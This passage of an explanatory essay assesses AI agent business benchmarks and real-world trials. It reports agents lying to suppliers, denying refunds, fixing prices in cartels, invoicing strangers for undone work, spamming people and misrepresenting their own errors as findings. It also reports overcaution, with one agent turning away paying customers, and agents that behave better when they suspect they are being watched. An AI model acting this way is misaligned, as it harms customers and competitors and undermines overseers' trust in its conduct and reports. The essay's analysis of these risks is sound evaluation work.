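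Models also mistreated suppliers and customers in ways that didn't involve a false price. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. It was also the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most customer refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in total across six Arena games.

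### Price cartels

Some agents in Arena agree on prices with their competitors. Companies that do this in the United States break the Sherman Act, the country's main competition law.

Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in early 2026. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that the agent recruited all three of its competitors. Tangermann writes in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that the price of bottled water rose to $3. The agent also deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it simulated months later.

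Later Claude models behaved quite differently from one another. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a run in which the model accepted a rival's proposal and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It often threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed price. But Andon Labs found no sign that Opus 4.8 lied to suppliers and customers, which it had seen Opus 4.6 and 4.7 do.

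Claude Fable 5 reversed some of that improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares it with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices in these runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of internal Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

Twelve runs per model is a small sample. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would appear in about one comparison in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more chances to collude. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because the share of its emails that were about coordinating prices was also more than twice the other model's.

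Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. At one point it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but TechRepublic reports that it later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing products between competitors. It also broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi.

Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs. But the same model sent a supplier a list of invented prices.

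Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than misconduct that does the most harm. Alternatively, its training may have covered obvious fraud more thoroughly than hard bargaining or quiet agreements between competitors.

### Does misconduct pay?

This table compares what eight models earned alone in Vending-Bench 2 with the conduct that observers reported, either there or in Arena:

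| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, colluded in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
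| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, refused to collude |

The two models with the cleanest records are at opposite ends of the balance rankings. Astra had the highest balance of any model in September 2026, before Gemini 4 Carbon passed it, so an agent can do very well without lying. But GPT-6 Sol did lie, and its average balance was only $1,087 lower than Astra's, a gap about as large as the spread in Astra's results.

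Whether GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 does better depends on the test. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena using clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this account to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who was citing Andon Labs' results. Distill Intelligence, which summarises Andon Labs' posts, concludes that misconduct doesn't lead to better outcomes. However, when each model worked alone, Opus 4.7 earned about $3,400 more.

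Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but honesty may not be the reason. It made mistakes that had little to do with honesty: it fell for scams, left its machine empty and, in Arena, charged well above its competitors for a Coke and wouldn't lower the price even when sales stopped. Fable 5 went back to lying and colluding, and it still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

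This is a correlation across a handful of models from three companies, and the models differ in much more than honesty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra also leads in software engineering, computer use and science, so it might have made the most money however it treated its suppliers. Models from the same company also share much of their training, so they are less useful as independent cases. The reports mostly describe examples of misconduct, so they don't show how much money each model gained from it.

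Some lies seemed to get the agents lower prices. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount after telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. It had been buying from competitors. The supplier that received Opus 5.5's false soda price matched it, which saved the agent 35 cents a can. But either supplier might have given the same discount to an honest agent that bargained hard.

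Refusing refunds is a more certain gain but a small one. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, compared with an average final balance of about $8,000.

Cartels are harder to assess because higher prices help every member, including rivals. Opus 5 earned $11,182 working alone and about $7,000 in July's Arena round. Some press reports present the larger figure as an Arena result, which makes its cartels look more profitable than they were.

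To better estimate how much misconduct adds to a model's balance, researchers could run the same model many times with and without an instruction never to lie or collude, then compare the average balances. They could also copy a run just before a negotiation and have the agent send an honest email in one copy and a false one in the other.

### The objection that it's only a game

One can object that these agents followed their instructions. The prompt makes the bank balance the only measure of success, and some of the simulated suppliers are dishonest themselves. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, the Arena prompt also included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a third-party summary of the company's work for Anthropic. Lying to customers may also be no worse than bluffing at poker if the agent knows that the customers don't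 exist.

Some of the models knew, or at least suspected, that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 wrote that price coordination "is allowed in this sim", then raised its prices. Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge whom Tangermann quotes, says that models used to be confused about being AI at all and now have "a pretty good grasp on their situation". The models' quotations come from selected runs, so they don't show how often agents think this way or how often it changes what they do.

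Models given the same goal behaved differently, so the instruction to make money can't fully explain the rule-breaking and deception. Astra didn't lie, GPT-5.5 refused to collude and Opus 5.5 repeatedly turned down cartels. Real businesses also tell employees to increase profits without meaning that they should break the law. If an agent avoids fraud only when explicitly told to, its owner would have to anticipate every possible kind of fraud.

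Fable 5 also did not consistently treat the simulation as a place where ethics don't apply. It wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 rationalised its misconduct this way more than any other model it had tested.

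The poker comparison also assumes that the agent is right about being in a simulation. To the agent, a real vending business run by email would look much like Vending-Bench. An agent that allows itself to lie whenever it believes it is in a simulation will deceive real people if it guesses wrong. An agent's willingness to lie in a realistic test is therefore still a warning to a company that plans to use it.

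Awareness of being tested also makes good conduct harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, saying that joining would be "risky and probably against the rules". *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model generally seemed to fear punishment and at times wondered what penalties the simulation might contain. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rejected collusion, saying that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but an agent that behaves well because it expects to be caught might behave worse in a business where nobody monitors its emails.

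## Whether scores predict performance in real work

A simulation may isolate the skills that real work depends on. An agent that can't keep a simulated vending machine stocked probably can't manage a real one either, and researchers can rerun the simulation under the same conditions. But a simulation may also leave out whatever makes the work hard, so an agent could score well and still fail in a real shop or office.

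Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, suspect that benchmarks leave out a lot, because AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They give three reasons. Designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do, and often choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically for the benchmarks.

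The best evidence comes from real jobs that resemble the simulated ones. Vending-Bench has the closest counterparts, because Andon Labs also runs real machines.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

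Part of the business was still simulated. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't send real emails. The biggest difference from the first Vending-Bench, which simulated customers with a formula, was that the customers were Anthropic employees who could ask for things, bargain and play tricks.

The shop lost much of its money dealing with these customers. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others began ordering metal cubes too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a large number of them and sold them at a loss. Customers also talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free items. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would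 end the codes, but was offering them again within days.

The agent also missed chances to make money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept selling it after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

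The agent did better at the work that Vending-Bench tests most directly. It found suppliers for unusual products, kept track of its stock and reordered when items ran low. This supports the view that the simulation left out a hard part of the job, though careless pricing was a weakness in both settings.

Agents also derailed in both Vending-Bench and the real shop. On March 31, the shop's agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next morning it said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver products. When employees told it that it couldn't, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security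 explained that the episode was an April Fool's joke. Like the Vending-Bench agent that wrote to the FBI, it acted on a false story it had invented, but it recovered within about a day.

Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire the agent, but thought better prompts and tools could fix many of the mistakes. It suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree with customers. After the first phase, Andon Labs gave the agent more advanced tools, which Anthropic says made it more reliable. Andon Labs introduced them all at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one tool.

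### Seven machines and their customers

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025) counts more than 500 customers and $14,000 in sales. Six language models had run the machines, and none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened.

In the report's most expensive example, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 ran a "Happy Hour" that offered $50 of store credit for $1. One customer ordered 1,000 of these credits, worth $50,000, for $1,000, and the agent let him pay with the credit he was buying. The agent also agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent calculated that the orders would cost about $493,000 to fill and had brought in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually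 cancelled the orders.

Reminding agents that they were supposed to make a profit helped them keep to that goal. They could evidently do some of the reasoning, but didn't apply it when a friendly customer asked for a favour.

The agents also lied in different ways. In Vending-Bench 2, they lied to suppliers to get lower prices. When agents ran real vending machines, nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found involved making something up to please a customer. For example, a GPT-5 agent falsely claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and when an employee questioned it, the agent gave the tool a name and a list of inputs. The models in the simulation were mostly newer, so the difference may reflect changes in the models as well as the setting.

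These offices are unusual places to run a shop because customers at each one usually tried to trick the agent several times a day. Andon Labs accepts that this makes the test less realistic. An agent in a hospital lobby might do better. But a business with ordinary customers can also fail to attract enough of them. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays an SFGate report, Andon Labs' shop in the city had no customers and was losing money fast.

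### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, a test in which agents had to think of a business as well as run it. It lists 15 real businesses, five for each of three models, all of which lost money.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a browser. The agents weren't allowed to contact strangers to sell to them. They had to give easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses opened on November 30, and the test ended 77 hours later.

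The losses come from Andon Labs' page and the revenue from Faisal:

| | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. Its advertising cost an average of only $65 for each business. It wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for the businesses it ran, and 21 times it asked for human help, which the test didn't allow. It also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

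An agent that did nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all 15 businesses. τ-bench has a similar weakness, since an idle agent passes 38% of its original airline tasks. Vending-Bench has less of this weakness because an idle agent still pays the daily fee, and a reasonable business can earn far more than the fee.

Keeping the money can be the right decision if no business is likely to make a profit, but Astra had little evidence of that. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' view that the model's conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

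Fable looks better when judged by revenue per dollar spent. Its revenue and losses together imply costs of about $1,710, so it earned back about 41 cents on the dollar. Neon earned back about 9 cents and Astra nothing. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something. Faisal gives 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At that rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to cover Fable's costs, not counting the cost of the extra orders.

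There were so few sales that a handful of customers could have changed the ranking. Fable's same-day funeral programme business took in $338 from two orders but had the largest loss, $503. Four more orders at the same average price would have put Fable ahead of Astra, ignoring the cost of filling them.

Three days is also very short for a new business, because it pays for its website and advertising at the start, while repeat customers and recommendations come later, if at all. Many businesses run by people would presumably also lose money in their first 77 hours, so without a human comparison the losses don't show that the agents did worse. The results show that agents could set up a working business and find a few paying customers in that time, but they are little evidence of whether an agent could keep one going for a year, which Vending-Bench 2 tests.

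The reported losses also leave out the cost of running the models, which can be much larger than the business's own spending. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents spent about $2,800 on model use and $360 on real transactions.

Each of those agents had $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. None earned anything in 72 hours. Most chose to sleep for more than half the time, including one built on Muse that slept for more than 40 hours in a row. An agent built on Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling over $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs voided them. Another, built on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. MMM-Bench's ban on contacting strangers prevented much of this behaviour, so its results don't show how its three models would have acted without the rule.

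### Office work judged by an employer

TheAgentCompany's tasks are simple enough for a program to check most of the results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work, with people judging how well it does them.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Like an employee, a model had to gather background information and use tools. Epoch AI graded the results with a rubric that it would also apply to a person's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI.

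Hong and colleagues found that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They still consider this a failure, because a manager would have sent back every one of those tasks. The score resembles TravelPlanner's micro pass rate, which counts individual constraints and can be high even when no plan is usable.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of their runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one.

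A second report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), followed on November 17, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's work tasks. None of the six met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

AI can do some of Epoch AI's work. Before publishing the October results, the team removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the test will include only work that AI can't yet do well enough, and the result will still be "none met the standard" until very little of that work is left.

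### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index has a fuller record of progress. It tests agents on projects from fields such as architecture, graphic design, animation, audio and data analysis. People compare each result with a paid professional's work, according to Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation*. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

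When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Some of the rise may come from better harnesses, since Human Progress notes that one intermediate set of results used both newer models and stronger harnesses. That makes it harder to tell how much the models themselves have improved, though the distinction hardly matters to a client.

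This work is hard to judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom project in which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A grader that looked only at the picture could have passed the work. The center built an AI judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would, but concludes that human judges are still necessary.

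The 41.3% score is compatible with Epoch AI's verdict. The index counts completed projects whose requirements a client has described, while Epoch AI's tasks depend more on knowing how the organisation works and what its readers need. A freelance client can't tell in advance which 41% of projects the agent will do well, so someone has to check them all.

### What the simulations leave out

The clearest difference between Vending-Bench and the new real businesses is that the agent in the simulation doesn't have to find customers. Buyers come to the machine every day, and the agent only has to give them something to buy. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over an existing phone app for 24 hours. It made some legitimate improvements to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no revenue. An agent running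 a real vending machine in a busy office wouldn't have to find customers either, so this difference matters more for predicting whether an agent could start a company than whether it could run a snack machine.

Simulations also tend to have clearer goals. The prompt in Vending-Bench 2 specifies that only the bank balance counts, whereas the models Epoch AI tested had to work out what makes a chart good. This could explain part of the difference in office work, but not the losses in MMM-Bench, where the goal of profit was just as clear.

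People who try to exploit the agent probably account for much of the trouble in the office shops. Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers, but no customers who talk the agent into selling at absurdly low prices. Cooperative simulated customers may also make τ-bench too easy, since the agent did worse with real people than with most of the models that simulated customers. Designers could fix this flaw in current benchmarks by adding more demanding customers.

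Human standards of quality are harder to simulate, because a program can check whether a flight is in the database but can't easily judge whether a design is good enough to sell. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's test use human judges instead, which makes them slower and more expensive to run.

### Testing the same agents in both settings

A direct test would compare the same agents in simulated and real work. The available results overlap for only a few models:

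| | Vending-Bench 2 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | about 21% |

Astra made far more money than Fable 5.2 in the Vending-Bench 2 simulation but did about half as well on the freelance projects. Fable and Opus 5.5 earned nearly the same in the simulation but had very different results on the projects. Vending-Bench 2 therefore seems to be a poor guide to freelance work, probably because tasks like negotiating the price of soda have little in common with tasks like designing a bathroom. It could still be a good guide to running a shop.

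Fable 5.2 is also the only model with results in both Vending-Bench 2 and MMM-Bench. It made a profit in one and a loss in the other, but results from a single model can't show whether agents that do better in the simulation also do better in reality.

To find out, Andon Labs could run five models in real vending machines and in a simulation based on those machines' sales records, with the same harness in both. Each model would need to spend time at every location, because a busy lobby sells more than a quiet corridor. A human manager and a simple set of stocking rules should do the same work for comparison. If the simulation had no predictive value, the five models would finish in exactly the same order in both settings only about once in 120 attempts:

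1 / 5! = 1/120 ≈ 0.8%

The order alone wouldn't be enough, so researchers should also use the simulation to predict how each agent will fail, for example by giving too many discounts or letting stock run out, and then check those predictions against the real machines. They could also add real elements to the simulation one at a time to see which causes a drop in profit. Project Vend, which had real customers but an artificial wholesaler, came close to one such step.

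Testing whether TheAgentCompany scores predict performance in real office work first requires a human comparison, because the benchmark has no measurements of how well or how quickly people do its tasks. Employees and agents could attempt the same benchmark tasks and then similar ones at a real company, where managers would judge the results without knowing who had produced them.

A company could turn some of its past customer-service requests into τ-bench-style tasks, test several agents on them, and then give each agent a random share of new requests. It should check the actual refunds and bookings as well as asking customers whether they were satisfied.
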